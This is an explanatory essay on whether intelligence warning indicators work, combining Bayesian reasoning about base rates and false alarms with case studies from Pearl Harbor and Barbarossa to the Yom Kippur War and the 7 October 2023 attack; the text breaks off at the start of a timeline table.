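# Do warning indicators work? The evidence from surprise attacks and from tests

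## What is a warning indicator, and what makes one informative?

A warning indicator is an observable sign, chosen in advance, whose appearance should change the estimated chance of a feared event such as an invasion, a coup or a terrorist attack. Analysts usually work with a list of indicators. The method belongs to warning intelligence, which tries to keep governments from being surprised, and it took shape early in the Cold War. Around 1948, American agencies began to write down what the Soviet Union might do before it started a war. Lists for particular trouble spots, including Berlin and the Taiwan Strait, followed in the 1950s. The memory of the Pearl Harbor attack in December 1941 motivated this work, and *The Warning Renaissance* (Proctor, 2024) traces warning as a separate discipline back to that attack.

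Before a state can go to war, it has to supply its forces, move or at least alert them, and give the order. Outsiders can see some of these steps. Analysts who have worked out beforehand what to look for know where to direct intelligence collection, and they have already decided what a sign means before they have reasons during a crisis to explain it away.

It is harder to say whether indicator lists work in practice. Most of the debate has drawn on the history of surprise attacks, and there have been few tests. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2017) noted that structured analytic techniques, a family of step-by-step methods that includes indicator lists, had received little systematic evaluation.

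### Building a list and watching it

Pherson Associates' *Indicators* (2012), training slides from a firm that teaches analysts, starts with naming the event and clearly defining the question. Analysts then brainstorm everything an observer would expect to see if the event were on its way, across politics, economics, military affairs and other areas, drawing on similar cases elsewhere. Finally, they review the candidate indicators individually and as a set, looking for duplicates and gaps and asking how anyone would collect information on each one.

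Candidate indicators of a military attack come from general logic and precedent, from the adversary's written doctrine, and from what the same country did the last time it went to war. People who compile indicator lists value this last source highly, because a real operation includes steps that no exercise rehearses in full. American analysts revised their lists of Soviet indicators after watching the preparations for the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia. *Combating Surprise*, an article published by the CIA, bases a forecasting technique on the same idea that a pathway of earlier steps or conditions leads to the event.

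There may be more than one pathway to an attack. Proctor contrasts a slow build-up for a large conventional attack with a diplomatic crisis that ends in a smaller strike by aircraft and missiles, and suggests that routes this different may need separate lists of indicators. Analysts who had prepared only for the slow build-up could see few of the indicators on their list before the smaller strike.

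Watching an indicator requires a baseline, which describes what is normal, and a way to record departures from it. One chart in the Pherson Associates slides tracks political instability in Zambia over ten quarters from 1984 to 1986. It shows a quarterly rating of concern for each of about two dozen signs, from food shortages and capital flight to rumours of coup plotting. Another chart plots foreign currency reserves against a marked warning threshold. The American defence warning network uses graded thresholds. Its alert levels, called watch conditions or WATCHCONs, change when a threat meets criteria set beforehand.

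The general rule is therefore to raise the alert when enough signs appear, but "enough" is hard to define. A long list covers many possible preparations. Even a great mobilisation will involve only a small share of them, and collectors will see only some of that share, so waiting for most of the listed signs to appear means waiting too long. Timing is also hard to judge, because the gap between preparation and action varies. Some of the Soviet units that entered Czechoslovakia on 20–21 August 1968 had been mobilised and standing at the border since early May, whereas the preparations for the Soviet intervention in Hungary in 1956 took a few days. Compilers used to sort signs into long-range and short-range ones, but largely gave that up after experiences like these.

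### Valid signs that tell the analyst little

Pherson Associates list five qualities of a good indicator:

- **Observable and collectible.** Somebody has a fair prospect of seeing the sign and reporting it. Compilers of military lists have bent this rule and kept signs that they hardly expected to detect, since a source may turn up by luck.
- **Valid.** The sign really tracks the event it is meant to track.
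- **Reliable.** Different observers looking at the same facts would record the same thing. Words like "nervous" or "abnormal" fail here until someone defines them.
- **Stable.** The sign keeps its meaning over time, so that analysts can compare this month with last year.
- **Unique.** The sign points to the feared event and to little else.

Much of the trouble with indicators is that a valid sign of attack may not be unique to attacks. Armies move before they attack, so troop movement is a valid sign, but they also move for exercises. An analyst therefore needs to know the sign's diagnosticity, which is the probability of seeing it if an attack is coming divided by the probability of seeing it if one is not. A ratio of 1 means that the sign does not change the odds of an attack.

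The table sets four signs against two explanations for a burst of military activity. The percentages are inventions for the sake of illustration.

| Sign | Chance of seeing it if an attack is coming | Chance of seeing it if this is an exercise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troops move towards the border | 95% | 90% | 1.1 |
| Soldiers lose their leave | 80% | 40% | 2 |
| Front-line units draw live ammunition | 80% | 5% | 16 |
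| Reservists stay in uniform past the legal peacetime limit | 40% | 2% | 20 |

Of the indicators in the table, troop movement accompanies attacks most often but is the least useful for telling an attack from an exercise. The reservist indicator is the most useful for that purpose, though it accompanies attacks least often. More than half of attacks would come without it, so its absence is weak reassurance, but seeing it should considerably raise an analyst's estimate of the chance of an attack.

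Real signs are seldom as clear as those in the lower rows. On 9 May 1968, a Soviet regiment at the Czechoslovak border reportedly received its basic load of ammunition and then had to return it. The invasion came more than three months later. An analyst who took the ammunition as proof of an imminent attack would have correctly predicted which army would invade which country, but expected the invasion months too early.

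Pherson Associates offer a procedure called the Indicators Validator to weed out signs like troop movements. The analyst writes mutually exclusive scenarios across the top of a grid and candidate signs down the side, then rates how likely each sign is to appear under each scenario, on a five-step scale from highly likely to highly unlikely. The analyst then drops signs that could appear under almost any scenario and moves to the top those that are likely under one scenario and unlikely under the others.

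This practice is sensible but has limits. The ratings are judgements, not measured frequencies, and they show only how well a sign distinguishes between the scenarios on the grid. Live ammunition separates an attack from an exercise quite well, but perhaps not from a bluff in which the adversary wants to look ready to attack. An analyst who forgot to list the bluff will not discover this from the grid. According to the slides, targets also learn an opponent's indicators and adapt, which can make the indicators less valid. An outdated list can then make its readers complacent or encourage analysts to discard new evidence.

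### Why a good sign is usually a false alarm

How much a sign should change an analyst's estimate of the event's probability also depends on the base rate, which is how often the event happens in a period of a given length, regardless of any signs. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose that an attack comes in 1 week out of 500, or about once every ten years. A sign appears before 90% of attacks (its hit rate) and in 5% of quiet weeks (its false-alarm rate). The ratio of the two rates is 18, which is higher than for most of the signs in the table above. If the sign appears this week, how likely is an attack?

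Counting is the easiest way to see the answer. Of 10,000 weeks, 20 precede an attack and 9,980 are quiet. The sign appears in 18 of the 20 (90%) and in 499 of the 9,980 (5%). That makes 517 weeks with the sign, and an attack follows in 18 of them. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, packs the same count into one line:

P(attack, given the sign) = (0.90 × 0.002) ÷ (0.90 × 0.002 + 0.05 × 0.998) ≈ 0.035

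The chance is about 3.5%, or about 28 false alarms for each true one (499 ÷ 18). In the terms that the historian Roberta Wohlstetter brought to the subject, the 18 true alarms are signals and the 499 false ones are noise, and an analyst can't tell from the sign itself which of the two it is.

The sign is still informative, because it raises the chance of attack more than seventeenfold from 0.2%. Its absence is informative too, since an attack follows only 2 of the 9,483 weeks without it, or roughly 1 in 4,700. A weaker sign raises the chance much less. *Overcoming Ambiguity at the Operational Level* (2006), a military paper that applies Bayes' formula to ambiguous warnings, includes a case in which the warning appears before 75% of attacks and 25% of the time when none is coming. Because that warning is three times as likely when an attack is coming, it would raise the chance of attack from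 the 0.2% used here to 0.6%.

These figures show a weakness in a common definition. Pherson Associates defines an indicator of an event X as a set of observable things whose "joint occurrence would be very unlikely without the occurrence of X". Attacks in this example are much rarer than 5%, so false alarms far outnumber true ones, even though most people would call 5% unlikely. "Very unlikely" has to mean unlikely compared with X itself, which is a very demanding standard for surprise attacks because they are so rare.

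The word "joint" in that definition matters because several fairly ordinary signs can together be close to conclusive. Suppose a second sign of the same quality appears in the same week, and the two are independent, so that neither makes the other more likely in quiet weeks or in weeks before an attack. Their ratios then multiply (18 × 18 = 324), and the odds of an attack rise from 1:499 to 324:499, a chance of about 39%. A third such sign would raise it to 92%.

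The 39% figure assumes that the two signs are independent. If all the false alarms come from exercises, and an exercise that produces the first sign also produces the second nine times in ten, then once the first sign has appeared, the second is as likely in a quiet week as before an attack. Its ratio is then 1, and the chance of an attack stays at 3.5%. If those exercises produce the second sign only half the time, the chance rises to about 6%. An analyst who treats the signs as independent and multiplies their ratios will report 39% in either case. This is the arithmetic behind the advice to check a list for redundancy. It also counts against any rule that simply adds up ticks, because ten signs that all follow from one troop movement are little more evidence than the movement itself.

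### Where to set the alert

A 3.5% chance of attack is often enough to justify an alert. Suppose an alert costs a fixed sum whether or not the attack comes, and prevents a given loss if it does. The alert is then worthwhile whenever the chance of attack multiplied by the loss prevented exceeds the cost. At 3.5%, the loss prevented has to be more than about 29 times the cost, so a week of readiness that costs $10 million is worth buying if it would prevent more than about $290 million in losses if an attack came. Only losses that the alert would prevent count, so an alert that wouldn't reduce the damage has no value, however likely the attack is.

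Any threshold involves two kinds of error. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, which deals with the radars and satellites of the American nuclear warning system, calls them missed signals and false alerts. Lowering the threshold exchanges the one for the other. With the two independent signs of the example, over the same 10,000 weeks (about 190 years), the exchange looks like this:

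| Rule for raising the alert | Attacks caught, of 20 | False alarms | Chance of attack, given an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either sign appears | 19.8 | 973 | 2% |
| The first sign appears, whatever the second does | 18 | 499 | 3.5% |
| Both signs appear | 16.2 | 25 | 39% |

Relaxing the rule from "both" to "either" catches 3.6 more attacks and adds 948 false alarms. The change is worthwhile only if the loss averted by catching an attack exceeds about 264 times the cost of an alert. The loss from a nuclear strike might be that large, but the loss from a border raid clearly would not be. The correct threshold depends on the stakes, so analysts cannot set it properly without knowing how much the decision-maker could lose in an attack and would spend on an alert.

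The calculation also treats each alert as independent of the others, which makes lower thresholds look better than they are. Proctor warns that reporting every slight shift can desensitise decision-makers to later messages, in which case a false alarm does harm beyond the money spent on it. With a high threshold, long silences may suggest that nobody is watching. Proctor also points out that the earliest warnings leave the most room to act but are the most ambiguous and the least likely to prompt action, and that much of that room has gone by the time the evidence is convincing.

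### What it would mean for indicators to work

All of this concerns the sign itself. A government can have an excellent sign and still be surprised, so a claim that indicators "work" may mean any of three things.

Calling an indicator informative may mean that it discriminates, appearing much more often before attacks than in quiet periods. This depends on how the adversary behaves and how much of that behaviour collectors can see. In principle, one could establish it by counting how often the indicator appears both before attacks and in quiet periods.

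Or it may mean that the analyst reads the sign correctly, noticing it, weighing it properly against the base rate and rival explanations, and arriving at a sound estimate. Clarkson, Krasno and Kidd (1980), in *Indications and Warning Analysis Management System (IWAMS)*, a design study for the Pentagon's research agency, divided this work into monitoring, recognising a threat and projecting what comes next. They thought perhaps the major failure was that an analyst never gets through all the stages. They also described an analyst who completes them but fails to give an appropriate warning.

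In the strictest sense, indicators work only if the decision-maker acts in time. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* points out that leaders who receive an interpretation may take the right action, the wrong one or none. Proctor uses the term "surprise despite warning" for cases in which the intelligence service believed it had given a clear warning but the leaders were still surprised. Proctor also reports that most writers on the subject count a warning as successful only if it persuades or enables someone to act. The American defence warning handbook sets a looser standard, under which a warning succeeds if it makes a decision possible, including a decision to do nothing.

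The choice among these meanings changes how one scores past warnings. In October 1962 the Soviet Union agreed to remove its missiles from Cuba because it thought an American attack on them was likely, and the attack never came. A Soviet analyst who had read the American preparations as a sign of attack would have been right about the danger and helped bring about a sensible decision, but the warning would count as a false alarm in a table of hits and false alarms.

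## Were the signals lost in noise? Pearl Harbor and Barbarossa

On 7 December 1941, Japanese carrier aircraft attacked the American Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor, on the Hawaiian island of Oahu, and killed 2,403 Americans. Washington had been expecting war with Japan and was reading much of Japan's diplomatic traffic. American codebreakers had solved a Japanese diplomatic code, which they called PURPLE, in the summer of 1940, according to The National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor*. The intelligence from such work was called MAGIC. Seven administrative investigations and a congressional inquiry later examined how such a well-informed government had left its fleet so exposed.

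Roberta Wohlstetter worked through the 39 volumes that the inquiry published. She concluded in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) that the Americans had the relevant information but could not distinguish it from the mass of irrelevant information they also had.

### Too many signs

The decoded messages made it fairly clear that relations with Japan were about to break down, but much less clear where Japan would strike. Other intelligence suggested Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines, according to History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*. The number of messages about each target didn't point to Pearl Harbor either. Between 1 August and 6 December, American codebreakers read 59 Japanese ship-movement messages about the Philippines, 23 about the Panama Canal and 20 about Pearl Harbor.

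Wohlstetter also found that the signals were scattered among several agencies, so nobody had all of them. Bureaucracy held up some and secrecy held up others. The CIA's *Book review of Pearl Harbor*, by L. B. Kirkpatrick, highlights her account of how MAGIC circulated. A handful of officials saw each message briefly, had no time to review the material as a whole, and assumed that the others would interpret it the same way. Washington was also handling a large volume of reports from the war in Europe, and alerts on 17 June, 25 July and 16 October 1941 had each passed without an attack.

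Readers of this material tended to notice what fitted their expectations. A. R. Northridge, who wrote about the attack for the CIA, blamed a stereotype of the Japanese as too weak and technically backward to do serious harm. In *Pearl Harbor*, Northridge recalls a widespread belief that Japanese eyesight was too poor for flying or bombing. An American military estimate from about that time mentioned possible attacks by Japanese cruisers on merchant ships in the Gulf of Panama, but not surface ships approaching Hawaii.

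Anyone who reads the same reports today knows the target, so the 20 messages about Pearl Harbor stand out. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable after it has happened than it was before. In an experiment published in 1975, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow, and after the visits asked them to recall their estimates. When people believed an outcome had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had.

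Northridge describes an American professor with no access to secret information who told an audience on 5 December 1941 that Japan would attack the United States, probably that weekend, and would almost certainly include a diversionary raid on Hawaii. The professor had worked this out from the newspapers. Treating the prediction as proof that the attack was foreseeable would be the same mistake, because many people were making predictions about the Pacific. To tell whether the professor had a good method or made a lucky guess, we would need to know how many people reasoned the same way and named somewhere else.

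Wohlstetter concluded that governments must "accept the fact of uncertainty and learn to live with it", and that their defences have to work without a clear warning, partly because an adversary can usually reverse its preparations. Japan did not settle on the attack until the last minute. Kirkpatrick thought her conclusion too gloomy for the 1960s, because the United States had since built up the systematic analysis that it lacked in 1941. Better analysis does help with scattered reports, but it helps less with predicting a decision that the adversary hasn't made yet.

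### Too little about Hawaii

David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, rejected the noise explanation in The New York Review of Books in 1982, writing that the failure was "not of analysis, but of collection". He agreed that false signals had obscured the picture and that many intercepts pointed to war, but no intercept had mentioned an attack on Pearl Harbor. The Japanese hand-carried every message that named the target, and the ships of the attacking force communicated by flag and signal lamp. To predict the attack, he argued, the United States would have needed spies in Japanese government offices, regular reconnaissance flights over the Japanese fleet or listening ships close to Japan, and it would have had to start years earlier.

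The winds code illustrates Kahn's point. On 28 November, American codebreakers read a message in which Tokyo told its diplomats to listen for a phrase in the news broadcasts. "East wind rain" would mean that relations with the United States were in danger. The phrase was a warning indicator in the strict sense, supplied by the adversary, and the American services searched frantically for it. They found several near misses, including a forecast of a north wind and clear weather that might become slightly cloudy. Two or three witnesses later insisted that the real phrase had gone out, though Kahn thinks they misremembered one of the near misses. But the Americans would have learned little even from the real phrase, since they already knew that Tokyo had ordered its diplomats to burn their codes. It would have pointed to a break in relations but not to an attack on Hawaii.

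People who study warning distinguish strategic warning, that an attack is possible or likely in general, from tactical warning, that a particular attack will come at a certain time and place. The commanders in Hawaii had strategic warning. On 27 November the Army's chief of staff, George Marshall, told General Walter Short that hostile action was possible at any moment. Short replied that his command was on alert against sabotage, and nobody in Washington told him that this was not enough.

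Kahn's account needs some qualification. In September, American officials learned that Tokyo had divided Pearl Harbor into five areas so that its informants could report more exactly where warships lay. Nobody told Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the fleet, and Kahn agrees that he should have been told. Tokyo's request is perhaps the best candidate for a signal about Pearl Harbor in particular, but how much it should have counted depends on whether Tokyo wanted the same detail about other ports. On the morning of the attack, radar operators saw the Japanese planes coming, and their lieutenant told them not to worry. He misinterpreted the signal, though by then it was too late for more than a last-minute alert.

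The Americans did much better six months later. In the spring of 1942, Station Hypo, the Navy's codebreaking unit at Pearl Harbor under Joseph Rochefort, could read only a small portion of the Japanese naval messages it intercepted. *The Battle of Midway* (Station HYPO, 2025) describes how the unit's analysts reconstructed the Japanese map grid and concluded that "AF", the target of a coming operation, was Midway, a small American-held atoll. To check, the Americans had Midway report by unencrypted radio that its freshwater plant had broken down. A Japanese message soon reported that AF was short of water. The trick created a highly diagnostic sign, because such a message was likely if AF was Midway and very unlikely otherwise.

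Admiral Chester Nimitz, Kimmel's successor, still had to choose between Rochefort's estimate and a competing one. *The Inside Story of the Battle of Midway* (Safford, 2020) quotes the argument for getting ready. If no attack came on 3 June, the Navy might "look silly", but its ships would have time to refuel and return to their stations. If the attack came and the Navy was not ready, it would be Pearl Harbor again. Nimitz sent the carriers, and the Japanese did not know they were there until American planes attacked.

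Ariel Levite used the contrast between Pearl Harbor and Midway to argue that the quality of information matters more than Wohlstetter's followers think. Dahl's *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* also compares the two battles and concludes that success requires precise tactical intelligence and leaders willing to act on it. Reviewers disagree about which condition Dahl thinks made the difference. One, for Air University Press, takes him to mean that tactical intelligence was lacking before Pearl Harbor. Another, in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, takes him to mean that the information was available in both cases but only Nimitz was receptive to it.

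Two cases can't settle this, because both conditions changed between December and June, and by June the United States was also at war, with Pearl Harbor fresh in its commanders' minds. Midway is therefore better evidence about surprise during a war than about surprise at the start of one. The historian Azar Gat, in INSS's *Strategic Surprise* (2024), points out that attempts at surprise during wars have a mixed record, which he attributes to the greater readiness of countries already fighting. The political scientist Richard Betts, who regards a good deal of surprise as unavoidable, criticised Levite's book in a review essay, *Surprise, Scholasticism, and Strategy* (1989), and Levite replied in the same issue of the journal.

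### The trouble with studying only failures

Levite and Dahl included a success, but most of the literature has not. Chan (1979) warned in *The Intelligence of Stupidity* that retrospective case studies of warning failures contain important biases. Ikani (2025) finds in *Beyond the Binary* that academics still emphasize isolated cases of failure.

The difficulty is partly arithmetic. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a historian looks at 13 surprise attacks and finds that the attacker massed troops at the border before 12 of them. This sign is almost worthless if troops also massed in 90% of the crises that passed without war, and excellent if they massed in only 5% of them. The historian can't tell which is true from the 13 cases, because they include no crises that passed without war.

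Gat lists 13 cases, from the Japanese attack on Russia in 1904 to the Iraqi invasion of Kuwait in 1990. By his account these are all the attempts to open a war by surprise in the twentieth century, and every one succeeded. He considers the objection that failed attempts may be missing from the list, and answers that historians know the century's wars too well to have missed any. This seems right about failed attacks, but it does not cover attacks that a government planned and then called off because the other side got ready. Gat accepts that attackers can wait and still finds the unbroken record "mind-boggling". The record is less surprising if attackers wait for the target to relax, because the attacks that go ahead will then nearly always achieve surprise, however many others an alert has prevented.

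### What a consistent analyst would have advised

One way to limit hindsight is to write down what officials believed in November 1941 and calculate what followed from it. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) does this for an analyst in the Navy's War Plans Division trying to work out where Japan's carriers would strike. Blum and Paté-Cornell based the starting probabilities on their own reading of official documents, then used Bayes' rule to update them for two late-November reports, one of a diplomatic breakdown and the other of two Japanese task forces forming.

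| Possible target | Chance before the two reports | Chance after |
|---|---|---|
| Manila Bay | 55.3% | 85.5% |
| Thailand | 17.6% | 1.6% |
| Kurile Islands | 14.5% | 0.1% |
| Oahu | 6.2% | 9.5% |
| Borneo | 3.9% | 2.0% |
| Singapore and the Kra isthmus | 2.5% | 1.2% |

Blum and Paté-Cornell next considered the carriers' radio silence. On 26 November an American naval station reported that the carriers were still in Japanese home waters. After that, American listeners picked up nothing they could attribute to them, which the Office of Naval Intelligence took to mean that they were in port. Blum and Paté-Cornell put the chance of silence in any half-day at 80% whether the carriers were in home waters or in the open ocean, so silence could not distinguish between the two. They put it at only 50% near the likely targets and 20% near Japan's island bases in the central Pacific. Each quiet half-day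 therefore made it a little less likely that the carriers were approaching Manila Bay and a little more likely that they were on the long route to Oahu.

The shift was small. Even on 6 December, the calculated chance of an attack on Oahu within the next seven days was only 2.5%. Manila Bay remained the likelier target, and Blum and Paté-Cornell estimate that silence alone would have taken well over ten days to change that. The best decision in their model is still to issue an alert for Oahu on 2 December, because the losses from an unwarned strike there would far outweigh the burden of the alert.

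They assume that an alert on Oahu would do one hundred-thousandth as much harm as an unwarned strike, and acknowledge that only their "sense of history" supports such figures. On that assumption, a 1 in 100,000 chance of attack would be enough to justify the alert. They estimate that on 5 December the chance of an attack on Oahu within four days was about half a percent, 500 times that threshold. But if sending the fleet to sea and interrupting its training had done 1% as much harm as an unwarned strike, a half-percent chance would not have justified the alert.

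In the model, an attack is also certain to come eventually, so an alert can be premature but never false. Kimmel and Short, after three alerts in six months, could not assume that. Alerts also carry so small a penalty in the model that one would have been worth issuing in almost any serious crisis with Japan, so the date of 2 December is weak evidence that the model can time an alert well.

Still, the exercise helps with the dispute between Wohlstetter and Kahn. Kahn seems right that nobody could have predicted the attack from the information the Americans had, since even a perfectly consistent analyst would have expected an attack on Manila Bay. But Wohlstetter's practical advice still holds, because the fleet was worth protecting even if Pearl Harbor wasn't the most likely target.

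### Stalin's other explanation

Stalin had ample information before Germany invaded the Soviet Union in Operation Barbarossa on 22 June 1941, so a lack of it can't explain the surprise. Germany had moved about three million men to the frontier, too many to hide, and Stalin knew about them. He also received dozens of warnings, which Barton Whaley collected in *Codeword Barbarossa* (1973).

Whaley argued that the warnings failed not only because of noise but also because German deception had given Stalin a coherent alternative explanation, that Hitler was massing troops to back up demands and would present an ultimatum before any attack. Gat similarly writes that Stalin saw the build-up partly as pressure in the quarrel over Eastern Europe, especially Romania and its oil, and partly as a defence against a Soviet attack that the Germans feared.

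The alternative explanation, that Germany was massing troops to back an ultimatum, was hard to dislodge because it fitted nearly everything Stalin's intelligence services were seeing. An ultimatum needs a credible army behind it, so each new German division was about as likely under a bluff as under an invasion, which put its likelihood ratio close to 1. Rumours of war fitted too, since a government that wants concessions has reason to spread them. Only the ultimatum itself would have clearly separated the two explanations, and as long as none arrived, anyone who expected one could think there was still time.

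Soviet documents published since the 1990s show how this worked in individual reports. On 20 March 1941 Filipp Golikov, the head of Soviet military intelligence, passed on an account of a German plan, close to the real one, for three army groups to advance towards Leningrad, Moscow and Kiev. But he advised that talk of war that spring was probably British, or perhaps even German, disinformation. In June, Stalin wrote an obscene note on a report from a source in the German air force headquarters, calling the man a "disinformer".

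Some of this suspicion was reasonable. Britain was fighting Germany alone and wanted the Soviet Union to join in, so it was likely to warn of an invasion whether or not one was coming. Confirmation bias begins when analysts use what they already believe to decide what each new report is worth. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of invasion at 10% and then receives three independent reports, each four times as likely to appear if an invasion is coming as if it is not. Properly combined, the reports raise the odds of invasion from 1:9 to 64:9, a chance of about 88%. An analyst who takes the reports one at a time and dismisses each as a plant because invasion is unlikely counts the low starting estimate again with every report, and will still be at 10% after the third.

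The belief can also limit the evidence collected. Stalin was so anxious not to provoke Hitler that he banned air and land patrols across the border, so he lost some of the information that might have changed his mind. An indicator list offers some protection if its compilers include the rival explanation in the grid and write down beforehand what would count against it. To do this, Stalin would have had to name a date after which the lack of an ultimatum no longer counted as reassurance.

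Forty years later Soviet intelligence made the opposite error. In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet security service, launched a programme called RYaN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack, and told its officers abroad to report signs that the West was preparing a first strike. The signs included lights burning late in government buildings and a rise in the price paid to blood donors, although donors in Britain are not paid. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British, later said that many of his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming, but they sent the alarming information Moscow had asked for, and Moscow became more alarmed as a result.

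## Why do warnings go unheeded? Israel in 1973 and 2023

Stalin had plenty of warnings and did not believe them, which Richard Betts considers typical. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), Betts argued that major failures of attack warning come mostly from the psychology of leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates, and less from analysts missing relevant data. He developed the point in an article, *Surprise Despite Warning* (1980), and a book, *Surprise Attack* (1982). He argued that the victims of sudden attacks have usually had some warning, and that the attacks succeed because the response comes late or falls short.

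Warnings are easy to dismiss because the evidence nearly always allows a more comfortable interpretation, and leaders have little time to compare the two. Dismissing them is also usually correct. Betts repeats a story about a researcher at the British Foreign Office who served from 1903 to 1950, denied every prediction of war and boasted that he had been wrong only twice. He was right in most years, but his two errors were presumably the world wars.

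Betts was also pessimistic about remedies, because each creates a new problem. More sensitive alarms produce more false alarms, and people stop listening. An official devil's advocate ensures that someone argues the unpopular case, but colleagues learn to discount a person whose job is to disagree. Rules about which evidence to trust are no more reliable. In the Cyprus crisis of 1974, American officials preferred the latest raw reports to finished analysis, which contributed to an intelligence failure. Before the Yom Kippur War of October 1973, officials made the opposite mistake and disregarded warning indicators because finished analysis understated the chance of war.

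After the 1973 war, Israeli reformers proposed a special intelligence adviser to the prime minister, a stronger research department in the foreign ministry and more autonomy for civilian intelligence. Betts listed an American counterpart for each, but American intelligence had also failed to foresee the war.

Failure is "inevitable", as Betts's subtitle has it, in the sense that some warnings are certain to fail, since an alert threshold low enough to catch every attack would keep an army on permanent alert. But a particular failure may still have been avoidable, and failures may become rarer. Kahn and Levite thought better intelligence collection would help, and Dahl found cases in which precise intelligence reached receptive leaders. *Bringing Politics Back In*, by the political scientist Janice Gross Stein, cites a newspaper report that Israeli military intelligence foiled a major raid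 from Gaza in 2014. Betts himself expects better procedures to improve analysis, though only marginally, according to *Enemies of Intelligence*, Dujmovic's (2007) review of a later book by Betts. Even a marginal improvement may be worth a lot when a country could lose a war.

### What Egypt was supposed to need

On 6 October 1973, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. More than 2,600 Israeli soldiers died in the war. Israel relied on reservists and assumed in its plans that intelligence would give enough warning to call them up, but the government did not mobilise them in time.

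Israeli military intelligence had a theory, which Israelis came to call "the concept", about when Egypt would fight. Egypt wanted to win back the Sinai peninsula, which Israel had captured in 1967. Military intelligence believed that Egypt would not start a war until it had advanced aircraft or surface-to-surface missiles from the Soviet bloc, because it needed them to offset Israel's superiority in the air and strike deep inside Israel. It also believed that Syria would not fight without Egypt. The concept rested on reliable information, and events had seemed to confirm it several times.

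In 1972 President Anwar Sadat changed Egypt's plan to a limited war, in which his army would take a small part of Sinai under the cover of improved air defences to force negotiations over the rest. He could do this with the weapons he already had. Zvi Zamir, the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, later said he had passed on information about the new strategy. Eli Ze'ira, the head of military intelligence, denied it.

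In practice the concept worked like an indicator list with one required item. As long as the aircraft or missiles were missing, no number of other signs would count as evidence of preparations for war, and there were many. King Hussein of Jordan warned the prime minister, Golda Meir, several weeks ahead. Egyptian and Syrian troops took up emergency positions along the borders, and Egyptian soldiers got permission to break the Ramadan fast. On the night of 4–5 October, the Israelis learned that the families of Soviet advisers were leaving Syria. Ze'ira testified that this had troubled him because he had no clear explanation for it. He was right to be troubled, since an exercise would explain the troop movements but not the families' departure. He still kept to the concept, and his department was defending it a few hours before the attack.

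### Was the alert of spring 1973 a false alarm?

Israeli leaders had faced a similar decision that spring, when reports pointed to an Egyptian attack in May. Ze'ira thought war was unlikely. The chief of staff, David Elazar, was less sure, and the army stepped up its preparations, but no attack came. Many accounts put the cost of these preparations at about $10 million, though the figures vary.

The Israeli command thought an attack was more likely in May than in October, according to Betts, who had this from the political scientist Michael Handel. After May, Elazar complained that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers, and in the autumn, when he was right, he could not influence his colleagues. This is second-hand testimony about one man's influence, but it plausibly explains how an apparent false alarm can do harm months later.

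The lesson of the spring alert depends on why Egypt did not attack. Sadat wrote in his memoirs that he had never intended to go to war in May and had staged the preparations as a deception. If so, the signs were false, and Egypt could produce them whenever it liked. Other accounts hold that Egypt had a real plan and postponed it, in which case the signs were sound, the date was wrong, and Elazar deserved more of a hearing in October. A third possibility is that Israel's preparations helped to deter Sadat. Avi Shlaim, quoted by Betts, pointed out that a warning that succeeds in this way discredits the people who gave it. Israeli leaders in 1973 could not know which explanation was right, but they treated the May alert as simply a mistake.

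### Crying wolf and getting used to a sign

Elazar's loss of credibility is an example of the cry-wolf effect, in which people respond less to a warning because earlier ones proved false. Normalization can happen without anyone giving a warning. People see a threatening sign repeatedly, nothing follows, and they come to treat it as routine. The Egyptian army encouraged this by calling up reservists and sending them home about twenty times in 1973. The build-up in October also passed for an exercise.

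It is reasonable, up to a point, to worry less about a call-up when earlier ones proved harmless. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for estimating the chance of something that has not happened yet, puts the chance that the next call-up leads to war at 1 in *n* + 2 after *n* harmless ones. After 20 harmless call-ups, that is 1 in 22, or about 4.5%, which may still be enough to justify an alert. The rule also assumes that the next call-up resembles the earlier ones in everything that matters, which is not true if the adversary has been rehearsing in order to lull the other side.

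A warning sign can also grow so slowly that nobody notices the change. *'The errors didn't begin on Oct. 7'* (Ilnai, 2024), an investigation for the newspaper Israel Hayom, describes how Hamas, the Islamist group that ruled Gaza, began driving armed men along the Israeli border fence, first in one truck, then in ten, and eventually in about 30 every morning. The Israeli division commander saw them himself. An observer who compared each morning with the previous one would have seen almost no change, but a comparison with a fixed date a year or two earlier would have shown a large one.

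The cry-wolf effect is easier to measure, and the best figures come from American tornado warnings, about three-quarters of which are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) examined tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 and estimated that a tornado would kill 12% to 29% more people where the local share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no such effect in surveys of about 4,000 people in the southeastern United States. A county's actual false-alarm record did not predict whether residents took protective action, and residents thought warnings were more accurate than they were. In a laboratory task about salting icy roads, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) found that a slightly lower rate of false alarms made no significant difference to whether people followed advice, but giving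 them the probability of frost did.

So false alarms do not always make people ignore later warnings, and including a probability may help. But tornado warnings are only loosely comparable to warnings of war. Sheltering from a tornado takes a household a few minutes, while a general who mobilises for a false alarm spends millions and may lose the next argument over whether to mobilise. An enemy can also stage exercises that look like preparations for an attack.

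### The night of 6–7 October 2023

Fifty years and a day after the Yom Kippur attack, thousands of attackers led by Hamas crossed from Gaza into Israel, killed nearly 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. In February and March 2025, the Israeli army and the Shin Bet, the domestic security service, published findings from their own inquiries. The table combines the Shin Bet's account, as reported in Michigan Public's *What went wrong?* (2025), with details from Ilnai.

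| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From the evening of 5 October | Hamas gradually activates 45 SIM cards in Gaza |
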